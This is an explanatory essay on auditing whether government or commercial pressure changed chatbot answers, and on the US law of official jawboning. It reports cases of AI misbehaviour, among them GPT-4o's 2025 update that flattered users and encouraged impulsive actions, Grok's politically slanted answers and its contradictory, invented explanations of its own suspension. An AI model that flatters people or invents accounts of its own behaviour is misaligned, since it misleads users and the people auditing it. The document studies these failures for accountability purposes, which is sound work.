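Suppose a chatbot used to name two candidates equally often when users asked who had the better tax plan, and now names candidate A 60 percent of the time and candidate B 40 percent. The provider may have retrained the model to give A's name a higher probability. Or it may have left the model unchanged and added software that adjusts each name's score before the system picks a word. The adjustment is the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, which is log(0.6/0.5) = +0.18 for A and log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22 for B. Both methods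 make the chatbot name A with probability 0.6, so nobody can tell from the answers, however many they collect, which one the provider used.

Camargo proves that the same method works for any set of word probabilities. If P(w) is the model's probability for word w in a given context and Q(w) is the desired probability, adding log[Q(w)/P(w)] to each word's score turns P into Q exactly, provided the model already gives some probability to every word that Q uses. Camargo argues, without a separate proof, that hidden instructions, retrieved pages and further training can overlap in the same way.

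The proof shows that two interventions can look identical, but not that they usually do. It covers one context at a time, and matching a retrained model in every context would take different adjustments for every sentence a user might type. Real interventions tend to be cruder. In May 2025, Grok answered baseball questions with claims about South Africa, and their irrelevance suggested a hasty prompt edit. Patterns across many questions are therefore useful evidence of the cause, but not proof.

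Other information could separate the two explanations in the tax example:

- **Log probabilities**, if the service calculates them before the adjustment. They would show a 50–50 split while the answers split 60–40. If the service calculates them afterwards, they don't help.
- **A reference run** of the same model without the provider's additions, which is practical mainly for open-weight models.
- **A change log**, a dated public record of what the provider altered.
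- **Attestation**, a signed record from the hardware of which model, instructions and settings were running.

None of these would show who asked for the change.

### Large changes with ordinary causes

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT far more flattering. The updated chatbot also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle. An outsider could easily have suspected a commercial scheme, since people may return more often to a chatbot that praises them.

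OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a more mundane explanation. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Automated tests and a small user trial had gone well, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. Staff edited the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

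The answers became more balanced again when the old version was restored, which is good evidence that the update was responsible. The claim about the reward signals comes only from OpenAI, which calls it an early assessment. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to favor a sponsor or a party, though it wasn't absurd to suspect a commercial motive, because the company was training the model partly on what users liked.

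An auditor who tracked only politics might have misread this episode. A flattering chatbot agrees more with whoever is asking, so a set of questions written mostly from a conservative point of view would have made ChatGPT appear to move right. Asking each question from both a conservative and a liberal point of view would have shown that ChatGPT had begun to agree more with both.

Several ordinary changes can also look like a single change. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced weeks of complaints about its programming tool to three separate causes. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning on March 4, introduced a bug on March 26 that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added a prompt line limiting reply length on April 16. Each affected different users at different times, so they looked like a broad decline. Even with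 full access, engineers took more than a week to find the cause of the bug.

A user, Stella Laurenzo, had meanwhile analyzed 6,852 session files and found that the tool was doing less research before it edited code. InfoQ (2026) reports that the symptoms Laurenzo described closely matched Anthropic's later explanation. An outsider can therefore describe a change accurately from a system's output, but separating these three causes required the company's own records.

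The table lists the main rival explanations, with pressure last.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Control topics shift too; a whole-system alarm goes off on the same date | Only the app changes, and the API stays the same |
| Safety fix | Refusals rise for a whole class of risky requests, whichever party or country they concern | Only one side of a paired prompt changes |
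| Changed news or sources | The change disappears with search off; rival chatbots shift as well | The change persists with search off |
| Filter error | Stock refusals; harmless questions containing the same keyword also fail | Full answers with a new emphasis |
| Software or hardware fault | Unrelated tasks get worse | The change affects one politician or product |
| Chance | New answers don't reproduce the change | New answers reproduce it at the corrected threshold |
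| Pressure | The change helps one interest while controls stay steady; someone has a record of a request | Topics on which nobody has a motive change just as much |

News can produce a shift that looks partisan. Fortune (2025) reports that models' associations between candidates and traits changed during the 2024 election study. After Harris replaced Biden, Biden's scores fell for almost every adjective except "incompetent", while Trump gained on "competent" and "trustworthy". An auditor tracking only Trump's scores might have suspected favoritism toward him. The researchers thought news events might be responsible but warned that the link was not necessarily causal.

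It also helps to look at where a change is concentrated. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why ChatGPT had started putting goblins in its metaphors. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as common there as elsewhere. A habit that came from an internet trend should have appeared fairly evenly across personalities. OpenAI then found that a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style also favored answers with creature words.

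OpenAI removed the cause of the habit when it retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4 did. An auditor looking for political or commercial pressure therefore can't rule out an old instruction or reward as the cause of a behavior just because the provider has withdrawn it.

### Narrowing down the cause

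The steps below start with tests that anyone can run and end with evidence that only people or records can supply.

1. **Date the change.** Find the last answer of the old kind and the first of the new kind. List every model release, outage, major news event and official complaint between them. Then do the same for several periods chosen at random. If official complaints turn up in most of those as well, the timing means little.

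2. **Check the control topics.** At least one should have nothing at stake. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* used pineapple on pizza, and every chatbot tended to side with the user, including those that refused to take a position on abortion. Their restraint on abortion was therefore specific to the topic. Look at different groups of users, too. On a 10-point abortion scale with refusals counted as 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72. The small difference hid the fact that the newer version had stopped agreeing with liberal users while still agreeing with conservatives. The trend fits Musk's public views, but the study concludes that its data can't show whether xAI intended it.

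3. **Compare the app with the API.** If only the app changed, suspect its system prompt, filters, search or memory. If both changed, suspect the model or the equipment it runs on. Log probability tracking can't choose between those two, as Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge.

4. **Turn search off.** If the change disappears, examine the pages the chatbot was retrieving and how it chose them. Grok 4's habit of looking up Musk's opinions is an example. xAI said the model had reasoned its way to those searches, and fixed the problem by editing the prompt, according to Willison (2025). The part of the system a provider edits to fix a fault is not always the part that caused it.

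5. **Replay the old and new system prompts on the same model.** If the new prompt alone reproduces the change, it is a sufficient cause. Next, remove its lines one at a time. Anthropic did this with Claude Code's prompt and found a 3 percent drop on one test, which led it to withdraw the limit on reply length. The method should also work on political instructions in long prompts. Kröger and Barkett rewrote Grok 4's published prompt to favor a conservative Christian worldview, and their test could tell the two versions apart. But they tried only one such rewrite.

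6. **Seek documents and witnesses.** Ask the provider in writing which component it changed between the two dates and whether anyone outside the company had requested it. Former employees, court filings and public-records requests may supply the rest. Save every official explanation, because explanations can change. In July 2025 Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) recounts, the company later blamed outdated instructions. Both could be true, but they describe different faults.

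A provider's silence is weak evidence of pressure, since companies also decline to discuss routine changes.

### The New York Times's replay of Grok's prompts

The best public example of a replay is a 2025 investigation by The New York Times, described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, which let them recreate the effect of each edit.

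One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the May 16 prompt, Grok replied that it couldn't answer without neutral statistics. In June, Grok replied to a user on X that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Under the July 6 prompt, which encouraged "politically incorrect" answers, Grok answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

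By July 11, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that xAI's first update after the "MechaHitler" posts moved answers well to the left, and that the company undid the change within days. A business version without the public chatbot's instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions.

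This is strong evidence that the prompts changed Grok's answers, but the overall shift to the right is less certain than the headlines suggest. If 22 answers moved right and 14 moved left, for example, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The individual answers and the difference between economic and social questions are more informative than the total.

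A replay can also test only the prompts the auditor has, so it would have missed the outdated instructions that xAI blamed for the "MechaHitler" posts. If xAI changed the underlying model during the same months, a replay on one model would miss the effect of that change too.

The Decoder concludes that Grok's slant resulted from deliberate editorial choices. The edits do seem deliberate, since Musk had publicly complained about particular answers and promised to change them. But a third of the answers moved left, which suggests that xAI didn't get everything it wanted.

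Other auditors could afford to do this. Asking 41 questions 20 times under each of five prompts would produce 4,100 answers and cost less than $100 at the prices assumed in the monitoring budget above. Obtaining the old prompts is harder, so a baseline record should include them.

### Why a chatbot's explanation is weak evidence

Asking a chatbot why its answers changed rarely helps. The system prompt is part of the text the model works from, so the model may repeat it accurately. It may also refuse or invent something plausible. The model usually has no information about output filters, adjustments to word probabilities or the reasons for its training.

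When X briefly suspended Grok's account in August 2025, users asked Grok why and got at least three contradictory answers, according to Gizmodo (2025). One was that Grok had accused Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* reports that Musk dismissed the episode as "a dumb error" and said that Grok did not really know the reason. Musk had an interest in playing down the episode, but Grok's contradictory answers support his claim that it did not know why it was suspended.

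Web search can make a chatbot's explanations of its own behavior less reliable. xAI said that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. A chatbot asked about its own censorship could likewise find users' theories and repeat them as fact, and an auditor who treated its answer as separate evidence would count the same rumor twice.

A supposed system prompt is more credible if the chatbot repeats the same wording in new conversations, on different accounts and in response to different requests, because invented text usually varies. The auditor can then add the text to an API request and check whether it produces the same suspicious answers.

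### Estimating the probability of pressure

Investigators can use Bayes' rule to combine evidence from tests and documents. For each new piece of evidence, they update the odds that pressure caused the change by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that evidence would be if pressure had caused the change than if something else had.

In an invented case, a chatbot becomes less critical of a housing policy two days after the minister responsible complains about it. The auditor first assumes that pressure causes 5 percent of such changes, which is odds of 1 to 19. The auditor then estimates that a change has a 60 percent chance of coming within three days of a complaint if pressure caused it, and a 10 percent chance if not. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the odds become 6 to 19, a 24 percent probability that pressure caused the change.

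The auditor then obtains an email in which a ministry official asks the provider to soften its answers. The auditor estimates a 25 percent chance of finding such an email if pressure caused the change, and a 0.5 percent chance if it didn't. The second estimate is above zero because the email could be forged or the provider could have ignored it. The ratio of the two estimates is 50, which raises the odds that pressure caused the change to 300 to 19, or a probability of about 94 percent.

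| Starting probability | After the timing | After the email |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 75% |
| 5% | 24% | 94% |
| 20% | 60% | 99% |

The starting probability is a judgment, because nobody knows how often pressure causes changes in chatbots. An auditor should publish the result for several starting values, as in the table. If a conclusion holds only for the highest one, the evidence is too weak to support an accusation.

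The timing would be much weaker evidence if the minister complained every week. About 43 percent of unrelated changes would then come within three days of a complaint, which would reduce the likelihood ratio to 1.4 and the probability after accounting for the timing to 7 percent.

Each piece of evidence must also add something new. If three newspapers point out the same two-day gap, the auditor still has one piece of evidence. Multiplying the odds by 6 three times would wrongly give 92 percent without any document.

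How much failing to find an email matters also depends on the search. If the search had only a 25 percent chance of finding an existing request, finding nothing lowers the probability from 24 percent to 19 percent. If the auditor had obtained nearly all the correspondence and had a 90 percent chance of finding such a request, the probability falls to 3 percent. Even that search wouldn't rule out anticipatory compliance, which involves no request.

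### Wording for each level of confidence

Auditors should state separately how sure they are about which component changed and about who caused the change. The proposed thresholds below are for claims about who caused it, and they apply only after tests have confirmed the change.

| Probability of pressure | Typical evidence | Suggested wording |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10%, or too uncertain to estimate | A confirmed change and no good evidence of its cause | "The chatbot's answers about housing changed between May 3 and May 5. We do not know why." |
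| 10–50% | Suspicious timing, steady controls | "The change followed a complaint by the minister. Pressure is possible, but we have no direct evidence of it." |
| 50–90% | An isolated component, plus a credible witness or partial records | "The ministry probably caused the change. We have not seen a written request." |
| 90–99% | An independent document that fits the tests | "We are confident that the ministry caused the change, based on an email dated May 2." |
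| Above 99% | Authenticated records from both sides, or an admission that the records support | "The provider changed the answers at the ministry's request." |

The housing case would move from the second level to the fourth when the email arrived. Phrases such as "linked to" and "raises questions about" are best avoided, because readers may take them to mean anything from coincidence to proven cause.

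By this standard, the refusals at America.gov and the abortion refusals that AI Watchman recorded belong at the first level. In the May 2025 Grok episode, xAI's admission and the pattern of answers establish that someone edited the system prompt, but there is still no public evidence of who made the edit or whether anyone asked for it.

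## Judging when government pressure is unlawful

Even if an auditor proves that an official caused a chatbot's answers to change, the official may have acted lawfully. Under the First Amendment, American officials may criticize a company and ask it to change what it publishes, but they may not use the threat of government power to suppress speech that they couldn't lawfully ban. Judges have applied this distinction in disputes over paperbacks, credit cards, insurance and social media posts, and lawyers now have to apply it to chatbots.

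### Four leading cases

In **Bantam Books v. Sullivan** (1963), the Supreme Court struck down a Rhode Island scheme as informal censorship. The state had created a commission to warn the public about books unsuitable for young people. The commission couldn't ban books, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles, thanked them in advance for cooperating, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to see what the distributors had done. One wholesaler stopped selling the listed books, although no court had found them obscene, and four publishers sued. The Court reasoned that people rarely ignore a thinly veiled threat of prosecution, so the wholesaler had not acted voluntarily. It still allowed officials to advise a business in good faith on how to comply with a valid law.

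**Backpage v. Dart (2015).** Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted to close the adult section of the classified-ad site Backpage. He had already sued a similar site, Craigslist, and lost. He wrote to Visa and Mastercard on official letterhead, citing money-laundering law and demanding that they stop handling payments for Backpage's ads. Both companies cut Backpage off within days. A federal appeals court ordered Dart to stop, and held that it didn't matter whether a sheriff could take action against the card companies himself. Visa said it had not felt threatened, but the judges gave this little weight because an executive would be unlikely to admit fearing a sheriff. A chatbot provider's denial that it felt threatened deserves similar caution.

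In **NRA v. Vullo** (2024), all nine Supreme Court justices held that the National Rifle Association's allegations against Maria Vullo, formerly New York's chief financial regulator, described a First Amendment violation if true. According to the NRA, Vullo privately told the insurer Lloyd's in 2018 that her department would go easy on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also published letters urging banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the NRA. The Court held that Vullo could criticize the NRA and enforce insurance law, but could not use that enforcement to punish the group's advocacy. In July 2025, an appeals court ruled that she was immune from paying damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

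**Murthy v. Missouri (2024).** Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued federal officials for pressing platforms to remove posts, many of them about COVID-19. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that none of them had standing, the right to bring the case, so it did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. The trial judge then let the plaintiffs seek more evidence of standing. In March 2026 the Trump administration settled, accepting a ten-year consent decree that bars the surgeon general and two federal agencies from threatening platforms into suppressing protected speech. A settlement sets no precedent, so the legality of the original contacts is still undecided.

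### Persuasion and coercion

Courts commonly weigh four factors, which the Supreme Court discussed in *Vullo*:

1. the official's choice of words and tone
2. whether the official has regulatory power over the company
3. whether the company took the message as a threat
4. whether the official referred to adverse consequences

The judge asks whether the message, read in context, conveyed a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. No single factor is decisive. Even a courteous letter or an offer of leniency can convey such a threat.

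The law professor Genevieve Lakier argues in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* that *Vullo* set a stricter rule than the list of factors suggests. Before *Vullo*, some lower courts asked whether the pressure was strong enough to overwhelm the company, while others asked what the official intended. Lakier reads *Vullo* as adopting the intent test. On this reading, an official may never deliberately use threats or promised benefits to get around the First Amendment, even if the threat is small or doesn't work.

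That rule suits chatbots because system prompts are so easy to edit that even mild pressure may be enough to change them, and a court that looked only for overwhelming force would miss that pressure. But Lakier acknowledges that the justices did not expressly reject the earlier decisions, and some judges may still ask how strong the pressure was.

Eugene Volokh, another First Amendment scholar, reads the precedents as letting officials urge a company to remove speech as long as they don't coerce it. He has also compared this with search law, where government encouragement can make a private search count as the government's own. If judges applied that standard to speech, even a polite request from a ministry could be unlawful.

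There is a good case against going that far. Daphne Keller, whom Lakier cites, argues that voters elect politicians to pursue stated goals, and that it would be undemocratic if politicians lost the right to voice those goals, even harshly, once they won office. Lakier agrees that some pressure helps make powerful companies responsive to the public. Officials also know things that providers need to hear. A county clerk who discovers that a chatbot is giving voters the wrong polling hours should be able to demand a correction without fear of a lawsuit.

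### What a plaintiff has to trace

*Murthy* matters for detection because the plaintiffs had thousands of pages of emails and many deleted posts but still failed to prove that government pressure caused the deletions. The platforms had their own reasons for removing COVID-19 misinformation and had started doing so before many of the officials' contacts with them. The majority wanted evidence that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform suppressed a particular plaintiff's speech on it. Three dissenting justices thought one plaintiff, the Louisiana health activist Jill Hines, had shown enough.

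For a chatbot, a plaintiff would need to establish roughly the following:

1. **A named official contacted the provider about the topic before the answers changed.** This takes emails, letters or witnesses. Some proposed laws would require officials to disclose such contacts.
2. **The message was coercive.** The four factors apply here, so the plaintiff needs the actual wording and not just a log entry recording that a meeting took place.
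3. **The provider changed the answers because of the message.** A baseline record and control topics can supply part of the evidence. A provider that had announced the same policy a month earlier would have a strong defense.
4. **The change affected the plaintiff.** Saved answers from the plaintiff's own account are better evidence than an average across test accounts.
5. **The harm is likely to continue or recur**, if the plaintiff wants an injunction. Weekly answers collected up to the hearing would help.

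The fifth requirement is especially important in cases against federal officials. The Supreme Court has largely ruled out damages claims against them for First Amendment violations, so plaintiffs must usually seek court orders about future conduct instead. A provider that restores the old answers before the hearing could therefore end a case against a federal agency without a ruling on whether the pressure was lawful. A plaintiff can seek damages from state officials, but may lose because the officials are immune, as the NRA did.

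The invented housing case in the previous section shows that an official can cause a chatbot's answers to change without coercing its provider. An American civil court usually requires a plaintiff to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, so the timing and the email might well be enough to prove that the official caused the change. But the official only asked the provider to soften its answers, and without some threat, a judge would probably treat the email as lawful persuasion. If the official had added that the department was reviewing the provider's tax credits, the same change could have resulted from an unlawful threat.

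### Who could sue over a changed answer

| Plaintiff | Harm to show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The threat itself, or having to alter its product | It may prefer to comply quietly |
| User | Pressure changed the answers this user gets | *Murthy* narrowed lawsuits by listeners |
| Author or publisher | The chatbot stopped citing their work because of pressure | Many ordinary changes affect citations |
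| Person described | An official used the provider to punish that person's own speech | An unflattering answer is not enough |

The provider has the clearest claim but often has the least reason to sue. In *Bantam Books*, the Supreme Court recognized the same problem with book distributors, who lose too little from dropping a few titles to make a lawsuit worthwhile, so it let the publishers sue instead.

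Whether users can sue is less certain. The *Murthy* plaintiffs argued that they had a right to hear other people's censored posts. The majority replied that a listener needs a concrete, specific connection to the speaker, since otherwise every user of a platform could sue over anyone's deleted post. A chatbot's user seems to have a closer connection, because the system generates the answer for that person, who may also be paying for it, but it is unclear whether judges would accept this argument.

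A person could sue the provider for defamation if the chatbot says something false and damaging about them. But the claim would concern the provider's conduct, and the plaintiff could win without anyone finding out whether an official had been involved.

### Missouri's letters to AI companies

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. He complained that their chatbots had put Donald Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism." Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* recounts that he threatened the companies with a claim for deceptive business practices. He also demanded all documents about suppressing or down-ranking any input to produce "a deliberately curated response", a demand that could cover almost everything a company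 records about training a model.

The table applies the four factors to the letters, with the NRA's allegations for comparison.

| Factor | *NRA v. Vullo* | Missouri's letters |
|---|---|---|
| Words and tone | Measured public letters; a blunter private offer | An accusation of misleading the public, with a demand for records |
| Regulatory power | Vullo's department supervised and fined insurers | The attorney general enforces consumer protection law |
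| Company's perception | An insurance broker said it feared losing its license | Unknown |
| Adverse consequences | Leniency for insurers that dropped gun groups | A possible deceptive-practices claim |

Three of the four factors point toward coercion. There is little evidence on the other because OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment to Platformer or did not respond.

Bailey's best defense is that states may investigate false advertising. If a provider promised unbiased answers while secretly taking money to favor a candidate, an attorney general would have good reason to demand its records. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and Bailey publicly attacked "this new wave of censorship targeted at our President", which makes the consumer protection rationale look like a pretext. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School called the fraud theory "performatively ridiculous".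 Lakier told Platformer that the power to enforce consumer law doesn't let an attorney general threaten prosecution to change how a company's products rank Trump.

Most jawboning cases concern the removal of speech, but Bailey wanted a more favorable answer. Lakier treats pressure to promote speech as a separate question that courts have yet to resolve. The distinction matters little for a ranking, because a chatbot can't move one president up without moving another down.

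The companies could have sued before their chatbots' answers changed. In May 2025, a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against Texas's attorney general, who had used consumer protection law to demand records from Media Matters, a group that had criticized X. The judges treated the retaliatory investigation itself as a harm. The right to sue doesn't help if a company would rather appease the official. Douek pointed out that the formal rule "doesn't matter" when political incentives favor appeasement, and that officials can use the documents they obtain to embarrass a company publicly.

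### Conditions in government contracts

Pressure through contracts is harder to judge, because an agency is entitled to specify what it buys. In a 2013 case about grants for fighting HIV/AIDS abroad, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could choose which programs to fund but could not require the American groups it funded to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. That condition controlled their speech outside the funded work. By the same reasoning, the "woke AI" order is probably lawful when it sets terms for the version of a model that an agency uses. An agency that used a contract to demand changes in the provider's consumer chatbot would be much more likely to lose in court.

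Officials can also pressure a company by threatening its government contracts. Lakier notes that the word "jawboning" became associated with President Kennedy in the early 1960s, when critics accused his administration of using antitrust investigations and the possible loss of Pentagon contracts to hold down steel prices. When an agency cancels a contract because of what the contractor said, courts usually balance the contractor's speech rights against the government's interest in running its operations, which gives officials more latitude with contractors than with other companies.

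### The Anthropic dispute

The 2026 conflict between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, tests the limits of that latitude. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

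On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, the department would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The supply chain risk label is meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage military systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* describes Anthropic as the only American company to have received the designation as of September.

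Hegseth stated a threat, so nobody has to infer one from such events. The parties disagree about whether the government was punishing speech. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026) argues that punishing a company for refusing to be complicit in something is not automatically punishing it for speech. But it cites Trump calling Anthropic a "WOKE COMPANY" and Hegseth attacking its "sanctimonious rhetoric" as evidence that the government was also punishing speech in this case. *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* (Calvert, 2026) describes the company's claim that it was punished both for expressing its views and for sticking to them.

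Two courts have reached different conclusions. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway.

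Lin relied heavily on timing and on the government's own words. The usage restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and granted Anthropic high-level security clearances. The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. In its memo, the department then justified the designation partly by citing Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials also kept negotiating after the designation and told Anthropic that a deal was very close, which would be odd if they feared sabotage.

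The government replied that Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without any penalty, and that officials acted only when it refused the contract terms. This is a reasonable argument for ending the contract, but it is less convincing as an explanation for barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin decided that such measures used the government's power over the public, not its rights as a customer, so the more lenient balancing test did not apply. She added that the government would lose under that test too, but accepted that the department could choose whichever AI vendor it liked.

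On September 25, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government in a parallel case about a designation under a different statute. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's conclusion that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing national security tasks. The title of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) summarizes the First Amendment case for the government, which is that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms and not from its speech.

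The two rulings cover different measures, so both could partly survive. The government might be entitled to keep Claude out of defense systems but not to order a wider boycott. The rulings are harder to reconcile on motive, because the judges considered the same events.

Neither case is over. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On November 20, Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had overturned rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government's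 appeal against an earlier injunction in the California case was also still open in October. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems.

The dispute was about how the military could use a model, and no one has shown that it changed what Claude tells the public. The dispute's effect on other providers may matter more for covert pressure. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. Such fear encourages companies to comply before the government asks them to.

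### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

The rule against jawboning prevents officials from doing indirectly what they may not do directly. If the First Amendment did not protect a chatbot's answers at all, a state might be able to order changes to them directly, and threatening the provider would no longer be a way around the Constitution. The Missouri letters would then be much easier to defend.

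*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) provides some support for First Amendment protection. Texas and Florida had passed laws restricting how large platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back for more analysis, but a majority said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards, and that a state may not interfere just to get its preferred balance of views. The majority did not decide whether the same is true when an algorithm responds only to users' behavior. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it lets an AI system decide which posts are hateful.

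In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, and let most of the case proceed. She allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed whether the output was speech.

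Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment should generally protect a chatbot's answers. The company makes choices about what the model may say, and users have their own interest in receiving information and using it to speak. The main objection is that nobody at the company chooses, or even knows about, most individual answers.

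The strength of that objection depends on which part of the system the official wants to change. A provider's written instruction about how to discuss elections looks much like a newspaper's editorial policy, because people wrote it to express a view about good answers. The comparison is weaker for an unexplained habit that emerged in training. If an auditor can show that the pressure led to a rewritten system prompt, that finding may therefore strengthen the provider's legal claim as well as the evidence of what happened.

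### Where officials may order changes openly

In some countries the government doesn't need to disguise an order as a request. In July 2025, a Turkish court ordered some of Grok's content blocked after the chatbot produced replies that insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison. An American official who demanded the same thing would have to explain why it wasn't censorship. A lawyer in Turkey would mostly ask whether the court had followed the statute, and might then challenge the statute itself under the European Convention on Human Rights.

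A publicly known legal power makes pressure easier to trace if the order is also public, as it was in that case. But a government can keep its orders secret even when the law behind them is public. India's rules on blocking online content require officials and companies to keep blocking requests confidential. An auditor there may know which law allows the government to demand a change and still have no way to find out whether it did.

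## Writing disclosure rules for requests, sponsorship and model changes

Secret government orders are hard to uncover, but companies also disclose little about requests they are legally free to discuss. A disclosure rule can require a record of who asked for a change in a chatbot's answers, who paid for one, and what the provider changed. Search and social media companies have published similar records for years, and chatbot providers now publish reports too. Most of these reports would not include an email from a ministry asking for less critical answers.

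### Reports on government requests

Google's count of government removal requests includes both legal orders and requests to check whether content breaks Google's own policies. British police use the second kind of request to get terrorist material removed from platforms. Google sorts requesters into ten types, including the police, the military and officials acting on their own behalf, and sorts the reasons for requests into categories, including "Government criticism". A register for chatbots could use both lists.

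Google counts items, such as web pages and videos. A ministry that asks Gemini to describe a housing policy more kindly doesn't name an item, so it is unclear whether Google would count the request. The report also leaves out milder measures on YouTube, such as age limits and the loss of advertising revenue, which are the equivalent of softening a chatbot's answer.

Request counts also don't show what a government wanted removed. Lumen, a Harvard research project, collects the actual notices and held about 43 million of them in mid-2025, according to Bellingcat's *Lumen*. Harvard Law School's *Shine on* describes how the journalist Aroon Deep used these notices in 2021 to show that India's government had requested the removal of hundreds of tweets criticizing Narendra Modi's handling of COVID-19. But Lumen depends on companies to share the notices they receive. Google shares only "certain"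 legal notices, and a request made by phone produces no notice to share.

The EU's public database of moderation decisions is larger still. Online platforms must submit a statement of reasons to it when they restrict a user's content, except when they are following a formal government order, and they rarely have to name whoever flagged the content. The database covers restrictions on what users post, so it would not show an edit to a system prompt.

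Chatbot providers mostly report demands for user data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 794 such requests for the first half of 2026, up from 309 in the previous six months according to OpenAI's earlier report. Anthropic received 22 in the second half of 2025, plus seven requests to preserve data. Neither company has a category for requests to change answers. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* does cover orders against illegal content, and reports none for 2025. It counts only legally binding orders, so any informal requests made by email or phone would not appear.

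Better reporting is possible. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, counted 532 requests to "alter or remove" content in the second half of 2025. Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026) describes a blog post in which OpenAI said it was restricting access to GPT-5.6 because the US government had asked. The request concerned access to the model rather than its answers, but OpenAI named the requester and the action on the day of the launch.

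A rule for providers should therefore cover requests to add, change, promote or remove any kind of answer, whether or not the requests were binding, written or successful. Providers that received none should have to say so, because a company could get into trouble for a false report of zero, whereas it claims nothing by leaving the category out.

### The 2026 jawboning bill

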